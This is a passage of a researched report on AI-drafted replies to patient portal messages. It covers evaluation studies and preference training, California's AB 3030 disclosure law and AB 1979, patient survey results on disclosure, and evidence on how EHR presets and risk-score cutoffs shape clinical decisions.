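| Sympathy or thanks | 81% | 85% | 94% | 99% |
| Medical assessment | 38% | 34% | 89% | 28% |
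| Medical plan or instructions | 27% | 19% | 82% | 31% |
| Question about symptoms | 5% | 36% | 2% | 29% |
| Question about medication | 2% | 30% | 5% | 20% |
| What to do if things get worse | 3% | 22% | 18% | 25% |

Untrained drafts included a medical plan or instructions about four times as often as clinicians' replies did, the largest difference in decision content. Seegmiller and colleagues warn that this could lead to overdiagnosis and overtreatment. The difference also fits the Boston experiment, in which drafts added self-care advice.

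Whether drafts ask too few questions depends on what they are compared with. Clinicians asked about symptoms in only 5% of the replies they sent, though some may have asked their questions by phone. The 36% average comes largely from the synthetic messages, where the form prompted the physician to ask. Drafts therefore ask fewer questions than an ideal reply would, but in this respect they resemble what clinicians send on a busy day.

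Still, a missing question can matter a great deal. In an example from Dartmouth, a 32-year-old woman taking an acid reflux drug wrote that she was constantly nauseated. The draft suggested she might need to adjust her diet because of the drug, whereas the physician asked if she could be pregnant. The draft's advice assumes the drug is the cause, and if she followed it, she might wait weeks before anyone considered pregnancy. Nothing in the draft is plainly false, so a clinician checking it for errors could easily approve it.

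Dartmouth attributes this draft to "the portal's AI", but it must have come from the research, because the hospital had no such tool answering patients. Seegmiller and colleagues use a draft about nausea, probably the same one, to explain their matching rule. The judge counted the draft's expression of sympathy as a match for the clinician's.

### Training on pairs of replies

The team tried to close the gap by training the three small models in two stages. The second stage, called TADPOLE, uses direct preference optimization, which trains a model to favor the better of two answers.

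1. The team trained each model on the 144,000 past exchanges, so that it learned to write replies like those of Dartmouth's clinicians.
2. The trained model wrote replies to 8,000 of the messages, 1,000 for each kind of content.
3. A larger model, Qwen2.5 with 32 billion parameters, rewrote each reply twice. One version had more of the chosen content, such as a question about symptoms, and the other had that content removed.
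4. The team paired the enriched version, as the preferred answer, with the stripped version, as the rejected one.
5. They trained the small model on these pairs to make the preferred answer more probable relative to the rejected one.

The last step minimizes this loss for each pair:

loss = −log σ(β × (gain on preferred reply − gain on rejected reply))

A reply's gain is how much training has raised its log-probability since the start of this stage. The function σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1, and the loss shrinks as the preferred reply's gain rises relative to the rejected reply's. The constant β controls how closely the model stays to its starting point. The team set it to 0.01, which constrains the model only weakly.

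The training rewarded replies for containing a certain kind of content, whether or not it suited the patient. No clinician chose between the two replies in a pair. The table shows edit-F1, with averages for the small models.

| Source of the draft | Sent replies | Ideal replies | Synthetic messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small models, untrained | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| Small models trained on past replies | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.18 |
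| The same models after TADPOLE | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.20 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, simple prompt | – | – | 0.25 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, prompt describing the content | – | – | 0.26 |
| Another clinician's reply | – | – | 0.24 |

Seegmiller and colleagues report a 33% improvement over untrained models. This is probably the average of the relative gains on the ideal replies (0.10 to 0.14) and the synthetic messages (0.16 to 0.20), each an absolute gain of 0.04. On the replies clinicians actually sent, TADPOLE did no better than ordinary training on past replies. The team suggests that these replies are harder to predict because clinicians write them in a hurry, paste in stock phrases and use information the model doesn't have.

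TADPOLE made the models ask more questions. On the synthetic messages, the score for asking a symptom question when the clinician asked one rose from 0.17 to 0.79, but the share of the clinicians' symptom questions that the drafts covered rose only from 0.06 to 0.08. A model trained this way would be more likely to ask the woman with nausea a question, but not much more likely to ask if she was pregnant.

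The Dartmouth team applied TADPOLE only to the three small models, not to all six as Dartmouth announced. The best of the three reduced editing by 25%, a good result for a model that runs on a hospital's own computers. Gemini reduced it by 26% without TADPOLE. The team did not adapt any model to an individual physician, though they conclude that someone should. Dartmouth nevertheless announced that adapting AI to how individual physicians communicate could improve accuracy by 33% and reduce editing by 26%. Patient Care Online's *AI Drafts for Patient Portal Replies* (2026) repeats the figures and credits both to TADPOLE.

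### Newer drafts with the whole chart

The results were much more favorable in Cao and colleagues' radiation oncology study, which used messages from early 2026. Two newer systems built by the Mayo Clinic scored well above Epic's drafts. The six raters, who had the patients' records open, thought that about 70% of the Mayo systems' drafts needed no editing, compared with 28% of Epic's.

In the clinic's systems, one model searches the health record and a separate radiation treatment database for relevant facts, and a second model, GPT-4.1 or Gemini 2.5 Pro, writes the reply. Epic's drafts used the vendor's prompts and a selection of chart items. Some raters found Epic's drafts reassuring but vague. They also became less complete as the messages got harder, which hardly happened with the clinic's own drafts.

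Cao and colleagues could not separate the effects of the model, the chart access and the prompts, but the chart access and prompts probably mattered more than the model. Emory's version of Epic's tool ran on GPT-4.1 until April 2026, so if Mayo followed a similar schedule, Epic's drafts came from a model about as good as those in the clinic's systems. The clinic's team had also tested its prompts on messages from the same department, which gave its drafts an advantage. The study left out messages that depended on earlier conversations or on attachments the models couldn't read.

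The 70% at Mayo and the 25% at Dartmouth measure different things. Mayo's clinicians judged whether a draft was good enough to send, while the Dartmouth researchers compared drafts with what a clinician had written without seeing one. A clinician may find a draft acceptable even though they would have written something else, as the Indian ophthalmologist did with the advice on hair washing. If both results hold in live inboxes, many replies would go out with content that the clinician approved but would not have written. The size of this effect is unknown because the models, specialties and chart access differed.

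### Which edits take the time

In the work by Poursoltan and colleagues that Xi summarizes, edits to clinical interpretation took the longest individually, but scheduling edits took more time in total. Suppose a physician reviewing 100 drafts edits the interpretation in 10 drafts, at 60 seconds each, and the scheduling in 60 drafts, at 15 seconds each. The interpretation edits take 10 minutes in total and the scheduling edits take 15.

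In the Dartmouth data, scheduling, billing or clinic operations appeared in 42% of the replies clinicians sent, more than medical assessment did. The models had no appointment list, so they could only guess at such details. Connecting the drafting software to the clinic's calendar could remove many edits of this kind without giving the model more influence over medical advice. Edits to clinical interpretation would be harder to shorten, because the physician has to think about the case however good the draft is.

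### Fitting drafts to each clinician

Clinicians often reply to the same message very differently. Seegmiller and colleagues had a physician and two nurses answer the same 40 synthetic messages, and used each person's reply as a draft for the others. The average edit-F1 was 0.24.

Two clinicians wrote different but reasonable replies to a patient with seasonal allergies who asked for something stronger or an appointment. One expressed sympathy and asked which drugs the patient had tried and what had helped before, but didn't suggest an appointment. The other asked six questions and told the patient to call for an appointment and to let the triage nurses know if the symptoms got worse.

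Clinicians agreed fairly well on when to express sympathy and ask about symptoms (0.80 for each, on the scale that compares kinds of content) but hardly at all on when to include a treatment plan (0.07) or a plan for worsening symptoms (0.06). Some told the team that plans for worsening symptoms burden patients more than they help.

A model trained on everyone's replies can only learn the average of these habits. The Dartmouth team, like the NYU researchers, want drafts adapted to each user. The simplest method would be to put a clinician's own past replies to similar messages in the prompt. Seegmiller and colleagues tried a version of this, with five replies per prompt drawn from the whole health system, and it helped the small models only a little. Restricting the search to one clinician's replies would be an easy next test. At San Diego's rate of about ten replies a week, each physician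 would have about 500 a year, which is probably enough for examples but too few to train a separate model.

Clinicians edit for local practice as well as personal style. Sharma and colleagues found that one of the main kinds of editing was adapting generic answers to Indian practice and patients' expectations.

Personalized drafts would leave more of the medical advice to the clinician, because they would propose what that clinician usually does. They would also repeat the clinician's omissions. Only 3% of the replies clinicians sent included advice on what to do if things got worse, and a model that learned this habit would leave that advice out too. It may be better to personalize length and tone but include the advice in every draft that needs it.

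Seegmiller and colleagues also suggest prompting the clinician to include a type of content, instead of drafting the sentence. For the woman with nausea, the screen might suggest asking about other causes. The clinician would have to think of the question, but the reply would not contain ready-made advice.

### Would better drafts get more use and less checking?

Better drafts would probably raise use, but by less than the ratings suggest. If use rose in proportion to the share of Mayo drafts that needed no editing, a utilization rate of 20% would become 50%. That estimate is optimistic, because reviewers have accepted drafts far more often than clinicians have used them in their inboxes. Revised prompts have had mixed results in live use, and neither *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* nor the Wisconsin study tested a better model.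 Emory has used five models in succession and could compare utilization before and after each change, but it would have to separate the effects of the models from those of its 2025 changes in message routing.

Clinicians tend to check a reliable tool less, and the Mayo study gives some reason to worry about the errors that remain. All three systems wrongly recommended that one prostate cancer patient repeat a PSA blood test every six months. One Gemini draft mentioned a drug that was not in the patient's chart, and another included an instruction to fast before a PSA test, which requires no fasting. Cao and colleagues did not count errors systematically, so the study doesn't show which system made the most.

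These errors are harder to notice than vagueness. A draft that cites the patient's own results and treatment dates looks as if someone has already checked the chart, and each detail is one more thing to verify, so Cao and colleagues warn that less editing may not mean less work. Their raters also agreed less about correctness than about any other quality they scored (a weighted kappa of 0.25, against 0.61 for empathy), although all six could see the record. The low kappa may partly reflect how similar the ratings were, but it suggests that one clinician's approval is weak evidence that a draft is correct.

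Researchers could test this directly by repeating the planted-error simulation with the same errors in vague and detailed drafts, and comparing how many physicians catch them in each.

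## California's disclosure law: when review makes the message the clinician's own

California's AB 3030, which took effect on January 1, 2025, lets physicians send AI-drafted replies about a patient's health without mentioning the AI if they have read and reviewed the draft. Otherwise, the reply must begin with a notice that AI was used. The law relies on review as a safeguard, but physicians in the planted-error simulation missed about two thirds of the errors.

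### What the notice must contain

The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 3030* (2024) covers health facilities, clinics and physicians' offices that use generative AI to produce written or spoken messages about "patient clinical information", meaning information about a patient's health status. An automated message that tells a patient to wait out a cough, for example, needs a notice. The law excludes messages about appointments, billing and other clerical matters.

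The notice must include a disclaimer that generative AI produced the message and clear instructions for reaching a human provider, an employee or another appropriate person. In letters, emails and "other occasional messages", which almost certainly include portal replies, the disclaimer must appear prominently at the beginning. It must stay on display throughout an online chat, and the patient must hear it at the start and end of a phone call.

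These requirements do not apply to a message "read and reviewed by a human licensed or certified health care provider". Physicians, nurses and pharmacists all count as providers. California does not license medical assistants, so a draft about symptoms that only a medical assistant had checked would probably still need the notice. Medical assistants used drafts in the Colorado pilot, and support staff used them at NYU Langone.

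### How portal drafts came to be exempt

The bill originally targeted the kind of tool this exemption now covers. The April 2024 version, in LegiScan's *Bill Text* (2024), applied to AI that generates "responses for health care providers to communicate with patients". Every such reply had to carry the disclaimer, and a provider who reviewed an online reply could add that a human had done so.

An amendment on June 27 exempted reviewed messages. The Medical Board of California's *Legislative Analysis* (2024) lists this change but also repeats a clause, apparently left over from an earlier version, that would have required reviewed messages to disclose both the use of AI and the review. The state's hospital and medical associations were neutral on the amended bill. In their letter, *AB 3030 (Calderon)*, Farouk and Soares (2024) acknowledged that patients want to know whether messages came from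 their doctors or from AI.

Under the final law, patients don't get that information in the most common case. With Epic's tool, a clinician has to open the draft as a reply and send it, so nearly every draft that a licensed clinician sends is exempt.

### How much review is enough

The statute does not define "read and reviewed". It sets no minimum time and does not require the provider to open the chart, change anything or keep a record of the review. A physician who reads a draft for five seconds and sends it unchanged probably meets the standard, as does one who checks the chart and rewrites half of the draft. The law does not regulate the content of the messages, according to an analysis on LexBlog.

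The exemption makes sense if review turns the draft into the clinician's own statement. Physicians have long taken responsibility for letters they sign, even when someone else prepared them. But a physician who dictates a letter has usually decided what to tell the patient before anyone types it. A physician reviewing an AI draft may read the model's advice first, and the Boston experiment suggests that this can change what the patient is told. Review can therefore make clinicians responsible for advice they would not otherwise have given.

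Regulators would also struggle to check whether a review was adequate. The audit log is little help, because a clinician can look at a draft for a minute and still miss a possible blood clot. A better test would be to plant errors in a few practice drafts and measure how many a clinic's staff catch, but AB 3030 does not require this or anything similar.

### The Groningen argument about medical devices

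The Groningen researchers also relied partly on review, but to decide whether the drafting tool falls under the EU's Medical Device Regulation, which sets safety and evidence requirements for software with a medical purpose. *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* places the tool outside the regulation because it is not intended for a medical purpose and does not support clinical decisions. The researchers add that the responsible clinician always reviews the output.

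Clinician review alone could not support this argument. European law treats plenty of hospital software, such as programs that mark suspicious areas on scans, as a medical device even though a clinician checks every result. The argument depends on the tool's purpose, which is the reason for the instruction to give no medical advice. The norovirus draft did contain advice, but one such draft doesn't make the tool a medical device, because under the regulation that depends mainly on what the maker intends.

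The researchers acknowledge that patients mostly write about medical matters, and they suspect that their instruction made the drafts less useful to clinicians. A hospital that drops the instruction in order to get better drafts will find it harder to argue that the tool has no medical purpose.

### The 2026 law on professional judgment

A second California law, AB 1979, may apply to drafts even after a clinician has reviewed them. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on September 30, 2026. It takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to Paubox's *California bill would bar AI from replacing licensed clinical judgment* (2026).

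The text in GovBuddy's *AB 1979* (2026) defines a clinical decision support system by what it produces, and includes AI that makes a recommendation to aid decisions about diagnosis, treatment or the timing of care. A draft that advises a patient to keep taking lisinopril until next month's visit and the norovirus draft both seem to fit, whatever the hospital intended. No court or medical board appears to have ruled on this yet.

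When such a system informs care, the clinic must take reasonable steps to ensure that the clinician "retains the ability to exercise independent professional judgment". An earlier version of the bill, described in the Medical Board of California's *Legislative Analysis* (2026) from May, was stricter. It would have prohibited clinical decisions based solely on the software's output and required clinicians to exercise independent judgment when approving a decision. Clinical decisions included patient education and other communication that requires professional expertise, so the bill would have set a standard, though a vague one, for reviewing drafts.

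Under the final wording, a nurse who approves a draft at a glance has kept the ability to judge it, even if the nurse did not use that ability. The Governor of California's *California’s nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026) presents the law under the heading "Empowering doctors to make the final call". The heading is fair, but the law does not require evidence that a doctor considered the decision.

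AB 1979 also bars clinics from using AI to guide unlicensed staff in work that legally requires a license. This restriction could matter more for portal messages than the provision on judgment. If a medical assistant sends an AI draft that contains treatment advice, the software has arguably guided an unlicensed person in giving that advice.

### Who answers for a bad draft

A clinician who sends a harmful draft is responsible for it much as if they had written it. The Medical Board of California's *Legislative Analysis* (August 2026) says that physicians may use tools such as AI but must still meet the standard of care, meaning the skill and care of a reasonably careful physician in the same situation.

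It is less clear whether the software company and the hospital share the responsibility. California law already prevents them from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They can still try to argue that the clinician's failure to correct the AI was a superseding cause, a later event that relieves an earlier party of liability. AB 2575 would have ruled out this defense for clinical decision support and protected health workers from retaliation for overriding the software or relying on it. Newsom vetoed the bill on the day he signed AB 1979 (GovBuddy, *AB 2575*, 2026).

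Liz Ortega, who wrote the vetoed bill, described a "double bind" to Capitol Weekly, in which workers take the blame if they follow a wrong output and risk retaliation if they override it. The companies' best defense is that a licensed professional saw the draft and could have changed it. But a superseding cause generally has to be hard to foresee, and experiments have shown that reviewers often miss errors in drafts. A company selling a drafting tool in 2026 would have difficulty arguing that it could not foresee a tired physician missing one.

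### What patients prefer

Cavalier, Goldstein and colleagues (2025), in *Ethics in Patient Preferences for Artificial Intelligence–Drafted Responses to Electronic Messages*, surveyed members of a patient advisory committee at Duke University Health System in late 2023. Of 2,511 members, 1,455 responded. Each received up to three invented exchanges, about a refill, a drug side effect and a possible cancer on a scan. The researchers randomly varied whether GPT-3.5 or physicians had written the reply, and whether the reply was credited to a human, to AI or to no one. The credit did not always match the true author.

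| Replies | Share of ratings that were satisfied |
|---|---|
| Written by AI | 85.0% |
| Written by physicians | 75.6% |
| Labeled as human | 82.0% |
| No label | 81.0% |
| Labeled as AI | 78.0% |

On a five-point scale, satisfaction was 0.30 points higher for AI-written replies than for physicians' replies, and 0.13 points lower when a reply was labeled as AI-written than when it was labeled as human-written. The two effects did not interact significantly, so they can be roughly added. An AI-written reply labeled as such would still score about 0.17 points above a physician's reply labeled as human-written. The seriousness of the topic did not significantly change the effect of the label.

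The survey did not ask people whether they wanted to know about the AI. Someone can like a message less because of the label and still be glad it was there, so lower satisfaction is weak evidence against disclosure. Respondents were also older, better educated and more often white than those who did not respond, and they were judging replies to someone else's problem. *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication*, a systematic review, suggests that people often favor AI for general questions but may still prefer a physician's answer when the advice is specific to their case. Many portal messages ask for case-specific advice.

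In a follow-up survey, 893 people ranked five possible notices. The most popular, which a third ranked first, was "This message was written by Dr. T. with the support of automated tools." That wording is accurate if the physician mostly rewrote the draft, but misleading if the draft went out unchanged.

### What health systems tell them

Health systems differ on whether they tell patients about AI drafting. The New York Times' *That Message From Your Doctor?* reported in September 2024 that many patients did not know software was writing the replies. MHAOnline's *Patients Not Told AI Drafted Messages From Their Doctors* lists NYU Langone, the University of Wisconsin and Stanford among the systems that did not tell patients.

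UC San Diego adds the disclosure described earlier. Becker's Hospital Review's *Should health systems disclose when they're using AI?* reports that some members of the university's AI governance committee questioned the need for a notice, because clinicians already use other shortcuts and a mention of AI could worry patients, but the committee decided that transparency was necessary. Cavalier and colleagues wrote that Duke was adopting the short notice its patients preferred. One Colorado health system inserts a disclosure that doctors can delete, according to Fast Company Middle East.

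Stanford and UC San Diego are subject to the same state law, and its exemption lets both continue their existing practices. UC San Diego's notice would not meet the law's requirements for an unreviewed message, because it appears with the sign-off and doesn't explain how to reach a person.

### The case for and against telling patients

Cavalier and colleagues favor disclosure because the source of medical advice is relevant to the patient, and hiding it widens the gap in power between patient and clinician. In 2024, the Federation of State Medical Boards similarly recommended that boards require licensees to be transparent about their use of AI, with no exception for reviewed messages. Disclosure may also have a practical benefit that Cavalier and colleagues do not discuss. Patients who know that software wrote the first draft may be quicker to question advice that doesn't fit, which adds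 a check after the clinician's review.

The bioethicist Jennifer Blumenthal-Barby, whom Cavalier and colleagues cite, doubts that a bare notice means much to patients and worries that a full explanation would overwhelm them. Clinicians also send template replies without saying so. If every message carries the same line, patients will probably stop reading it, and it doesn't show whether the physician rewrote the reply or skimmed it. A notice might even make clinicians feel less responsible for the text.

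The case for disclosure is stronger, mainly because its measured downsides are so small. A notice would be more useful if it reflected how much of the draft the clinician kept, which the software could calculate, although a clinician may leave a sentence unchanged after considering it carefully.

### Replies that no clinician reviews

As of late 2026, no health system appears to send AI-written clinical replies to messages sent to a care team unless a clinician has reviewed the replies. The closest product is Ask Emmie, Epic's chatbot for patients. The table shows how the two laws would probably apply to different messages.

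| Message to a California patient | Notice under AB 3030 | AB 1979, from 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment advice that a nurse or physician has reviewed | Not required | Allowed if the clinician is free to overrule the draft |
| The same advice, reviewed only by a medical assistant | Required | Probably barred |
| The same advice, sent automatically | Required | Barred if giving it requires a license |
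| Chatbot that helps a patient find a test result | Required throughout the chat | Allowed |
| Automatic appointment reminder | Not required | Allowed |

Under current law, a notice does not make automatic treatment advice legal. Only a licensed person may practice medicine in California, and the Medical Board's August analysis includes diagnosis and treatment among the things AI may not do. A chatbot can probably legally explain what a cholesterol result measures, but it probably can't advise a patient to stop a statin. Many patient questions fall between these two examples.

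*Epic launches Connectors to link its AI tools with third-party apps* (Landi, 2026) reports that Epic's AI agents can now perform tasks in other companies' applications, and *Epic explores AI agents for routine visits* (Diaz, 2026) reports that the company is considering agents for routine care. Neither plan involves sending drafted replies without review. If health systems begin to automate replies, they will probably start with scheduling, which neither law prevents them from automating.

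## Preset order quantities and risk-score cutoffs compared with drafts

When prescribing software fills in the number of tablets, physicians can type a different number, so they keep the freedom to judge that AB 1979 protects. But when hospitals change the preset number, physicians prescribe different amounts. Researchers have measured the effects of presets far better than the effects of drafts, so presets are a useful guide to how much software can influence care when clinicians are free to overrule it.

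### Ten tablets instead of thirty

The strongest evidence comes from a trial that randomly assigned 36 clinics and emergency departments at Montefiore Medical Center in the Bronx to two equal groups (Bachhuber, Nash and colleagues, 2021, *Effect of Changing Electronic Health Record Opioid Analgesic Dispense Quantity Defaults*). In one, the software began to fill in 10 tablets for every new opioid painkiller prescription. In the other, it kept its old settings, usually 30 tablets or a blank field. Prescribers in both groups could type any number. The team chose 10 because it is a three-to-five-day supply for most people.

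The share of prescriptions for 10 tablets or fewer rose from 38.3% to 54.1% at the sites with the new preset, and from 28.4% to 36.0% at the sites without it. After adjusting for differences between sites, prescribers and patients, the team attributed a rise of 7.6 percentage points to the preset. The effect grew slightly after the first six months, so prescribers did not learn to override the preset. Patients did not need significantly more repeat prescriptions.

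The evidence that the preset reduced the average number of tablets prescribed is weaker. Bachhuber and colleagues estimate a reduction of 2.1 tablets, but the unadjusted average fell by 6.9 tablets at the sites with the preset and by 10.4 at the sites without it. The estimate therefore depends heavily on the adjustment.

At Michigan Medicine, researchers lowered the preset opioid prescription from 30 doses to 12 for teenagers and young adults having their tonsils removed. They chose 12 after asking patients how many doses they had used. Compared with a control group, the share of prescriptions for 12 doses rose by 45.3 percentage points, and the number of doses prescribed fell by 29.2%. The researchers deliberately did not announce the change. Chua, Thorne and colleagues interviewed 16 of the surgeons afterward for *Surgeons’ Perspectives on Changing the Default Number of Doses for Opioid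 Prescriptions* (2023), and none had noticed it. Ten had written at least one 12-dose prescription, and several of these ten believed the new preset had not affected them.

Presets can also increase prescribing. In a Memphis emergency department, the software had filled in 20 tablets for the most commonly prescribed opioid. *Reduction in Opioid Prescribing After Removal of Electronic Health Record Defaults* (Lord, Walker and colleagues, 2026) reports that tablets per prescription fell by 15% after the hospital removed the preset and prescribers had to enter a number themselves. The study had no comparison group, and Bachhuber and colleagues describe mixed results from two earlier studies of removing presets.

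### Generic drugs, statins and platelet counts

Penn Medicine, the University of Pennsylvania's health system, tried two ways of getting physicians to prescribe generic drugs. In the first, a search for a brand-name drug showed only its generic equivalents, and physicians had to click another tab to see the brands. Generic prescribing rose by 5.4 percentage points among internal medicine physicians, according to *Generic medication prescription rates after health system-wide redesign of default options* (2016). The second, introduced for all specialties in November 2014, added a checkbox labeled "dispense as written" to the prescription screen. If the physician left the box empty, the patient got the generic.

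Penn Medicine reports that generic prescribing for 10 common conditions then rose at once from 75% to more than 98%, and that the rate was similar two and a half years later. The exception was Synthroid, a thyroid drug that gives different hormone levels from its generic version. Physicians ticked the box for Synthroid 22% of the time, so they overrode the preset more often when they had a medical reason.

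The health system later made 90 days the preset supply for statins, which lower cholesterol. Mehta, Fanaroff and colleagues (2025), in *Change in Default Prescription Length and Statin Prescribing Behavior*, compared statins with a thyroid drug whose settings had not changed. They estimate that the preset raised the share of 90-day prescriptions by 20.3 percentage points. It also narrowed the gap in that share between Hispanic and non-Hispanic White patients from 19.9 to 6.9 points.

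*Effectiveness of non-interruptive nudge interventions in electronic health records*, a systematic review, covers nine changes to presets in hospitals. Orders changed substantially in every case, although some studies were at serious risk of bias. In one study, researchers preset an order for a platelet count after a blood transfusion. The share of patients with an order rose from 7% to 59.4%, then fell to 7.5% when the researchers removed the preset, so the preset very likely caused the change.

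The table gives estimates of how many decisions each preset changed. The last column is the preset's effect divided by the share of decisions that would not have matched the preset without it.

| Preset | Followed, with the preset | Expected without it | Share of the other decisions changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 opioid tablets or fewer (Bronx) | 54.1% | 46.5% | 14% |
| Generic drug (Pennsylvania) | 98% | 75% | 92% |
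| 90-day statin supply (Pennsylvania) | 91.7% | 71.4% | 71% |
| Platelet count after transfusion | 59.4% | 7% | 56% |

A preset can't change a decision that already agrees with it. In *Effect of an Electronic Health Record "Nudge" on Opioid Prescribing*, Ancker, Gossey and colleagues (2020) found that a new opioid preset changed prescribing only where few prescriptions had matched the recommended amount beforehand. A draft likewise doesn't change the advice a patient gets when the clinician would have given the same advice anyway.

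### Cutoffs that decide who gets attention

A cutoff in a prediction tool is a preset that the individual clinician usually can't change. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined software that health systems use to choose patients for programs offering extra nursing and primary care. At the academic hospital in the study, the system automatically identified patients for enrollment if their risk score was above the 97th percentile. It referred patients above the 55th percentile to their primary care physician, who decided whether the program would help.

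The software's manufacturer designed the score to predict health care costs. Less money is spent on Black patients than on equally sick White patients, so the score understated how sick Black patients were. At the 97th percentile of the score, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8.

Physicians corrected little of this, even though they received information about each referred patient. Black patients made up 19.2% of those enrolled. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3%, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Choosing the patients with the most predicted illness at each score would have given 26.9%, so physicians closed about a tenth of the gap.

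More than half of the patients identified by the automatic cutoff never joined the program. About 3% of patients must have been above the cutoff, which was the 97th percentile, but only 1.3% of the yearly patient records in the study were for someone enrolled. Obermeyer and colleagues explain that enrollment also depended on physicians' decisions and on eligibility rules, such as not living in a nursing home.

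The cutoff in Epic's sepsis model only triggers an alert. The model scores hospital patients from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes for their risk of sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. Epic recommended a cutoff of 25 for a first evaluation of the current version, but each health system chooses its own (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026, *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*). At 25, the model flagged 62% of sepsis cases at three Massachusetts hospitals, with about six false alerts for each true one.

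The right cutoff for a sepsis risk score varies a good deal between hospitals. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) reports the cutoff that would catch 60% of sepsis cases at each of four health systems: 14 at the University of Michigan, 29 at Oregon Health & Science University, 35 at MetroHealth in Cleveland and 37 at Emory. A cutoff of 25 would catch fewer than 60% of cases at Michigan. It would catch more than 60% at the other three, but with more false alerts than their own cutoffs would produce.

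Epic and outside researchers have also disagreed about who is to blame for a poor cutoff. Researchers at Michigan tested the first version of Epic's sepsis model at a cutoff of 6, within Epic's recommended range. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* reports that the model generated alerts for 18% of hospitalizations but missed 67% of sepsis cases. Epic objected that 6 would suit a rapid response team, while physicians and nurses needed a higher cutoff to avoid false alarms, Jercich reports in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. A higher cutoff would have missed at least as many cases. Epic added that each health system has to set thresholds for each type of user.

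These sepsis studies measured accuracy but not whether alerts changed treatment, so they tell us more about who controls a cutoff than about how it affects decisions. The table compares control over the presets with control over drafts.

| Preset | Who chose it | Who could change it |
|---|---|---|
| 10 tablets (Bronx) | The researchers | Any prescriber, for each order |
| 12 doses (Michigan) | The researchers, using patients' reports | Any surgeon, for each order |
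| 97th and 55th percentiles | Probably the health system | Physicians could decide about patients referred to them but could not move the cutoffs |
| Sepsis alert score | The health system, with a suggestion from Epic | The health system |
| Advice in a draft | Nobody directly; the vendor and health system chose the model and prompt | The clinician, before sending |

Drafting tools also have cutoffs. Emory, for example, limited drafts to requests for medical advice, a rule that applies to all its clinicians. They can ignore a draft but can't change the rule.

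### How a preset influences a decision

A preset can influence a decision by taking effect when nobody acts, taking effort to change, looking like a recommendation, or serving as the starting point from which people adjust. A draft shares some of these features, and which ones depends on whether the clinician has opened it as a reply.

Penn Medicine's checkbox succeeded in large part because the prescription went out as a generic unless the physician ticked the box. A drafted reply, however, goes out only if the clinician chooses it over a blank reply and sends it.

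An opened draft is more like a preset opioid quantity than a risk-score cutoff. A clinician has to send the reply or sign the prescription, and any part they don't change goes out as is.

Effort matters more once the draft is open. Replacing 10 tablets with 20 takes a few keystrokes, while changing the advice in a draft can require edits to several sentences. In the lisinopril example, a physician who wants the patient to stop the drug has to change "keep", then decide whether discussing alternatives next month is soon enough. A clinician who prefers slightly different advice may leave the draft unchanged.

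Some evidence suggests that the effort of changing a preset matters less than one might expect. Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues (2019), in *When and why defaults influence decisions*, combined 58 sets of results from many fields to find out why some presets work better than others. Presets were more effective when people saw them as a recommendation or as the status quo. How easy it was to stay with the preset did not explain the differences.

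Surgeons at Michigan saw the preset as a recommendation. One resident told Chua and colleagues, "We’re very hardwired to believe Epic." Another assumed that the people who made the order set had used data. Clinicians have less reason to make that assumption about a draft, because no expert has approved its advice and many clinicians have seen bad drafts.

Experience probably matters too. One attending surgeon thought presets guided busy residents more than attendings. Nurses and support staff might treat a draft's medical advice as a recommendation more often than physicians do, but none of the drafting studies tested this.

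The remaining possibility is anchoring, in which a physician who would normally prescribe 30 tablets might see 10 and settle on 20. The Bronx results show little sign of this. At the sites with the new preset, the largest quarter of prescriptions were for at least 20 tablets both before and after the change. At the sites without it, that threshold fell from 30 tablets to 20. The preset seems to have worked mainly by getting more prescribers to accept 10 tablets, not by reducing the larger prescriptions.

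The Boston results on drafts could reflect either anchoring or the convenience of leaving text in place. Researchers could separate the two by showing the draft next to an empty reply box and disabling copying. Clinicians would then have to type their advice whether or not they agreed with the draft, so convenience would not explain any remaining shift toward the draft's advice.

### Comparing a 98% rate with a 20% rate

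The figures for presets and drafts measure different things, so the higher figure for presets doesn't show that they are more effective. After the change at Penn Medicine, 98% of prescriptions were generic, but that includes the 75% that would probably have been generic anyway. Clinicians at Stanford and NYU Langone started from a draft about a fifth of the time or less, but this rate counts only clicks. The comparable figure for drafts would be the share of replies in which the draft changed the advice, and nobody has measured that in a live inbox.

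Low use limits the share of all replies that drafts can change, but not the share they change among replies started from a draft. Suppose a clinic's clinicians send 1,000 replies for which a draft is available and start 150 of them from the draft. In 60 of the 150, the draft's advice differs from what the clinician would have written, and the clinician keeps the draft's advice in half of those 60. The drafts would then change the advice in 30 replies, which is 3% of the 1,000 replies but 20% of the 150 started from a draft.

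If clinicians started 600 of 1,000 replies from a draft and nothing else changed, 120 patients would get different advice. That is 12% of all replies and 20% of those that began from a draft. Using drafts less often reduces the number of patients affected, but not the risk for a patient whose reply began from a draft.

At these invented rates, drafts would change as large a share of decisions as the Bronx preset once clinicians started from them in 38% of replies. Groningen's volunteers started from drafts more often than that, and Stanford's clinicians did so much less often. The real effect may be smaller, because clinicians probably prefer drafts they already agree with, and *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* shows that they tend to choose drafts with fewer errors. It could also be larger if reading a draft influences replies that clinicians write from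 scratch.

### Design changes that would make drafts work more like presets

The most important change would be to open every reply with the draft already in it. Clinicians would then have to delete the draft to start from blank, and the utilization rate would no longer be meaningful. Penn Medicine's experience suggests that such details matter a great deal. Hiding brand names behind a tab raised generic prescribing by about 5 percentage points, while substituting the generic unless the physician objected raised it by 23. The two changes covered different groups of physicians, so the comparison is rough.

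One-click sending would increase the difference in effort between accepting a draft and changing it, because a clinician could approve the draft from the inbox but would have to open it to make edits. Stanford and Groningen both avoided this by requiring clinicians to open the draft first. A tool that sent the draft after a few hours unless someone objected would go further, because doing nothing would count as approval.

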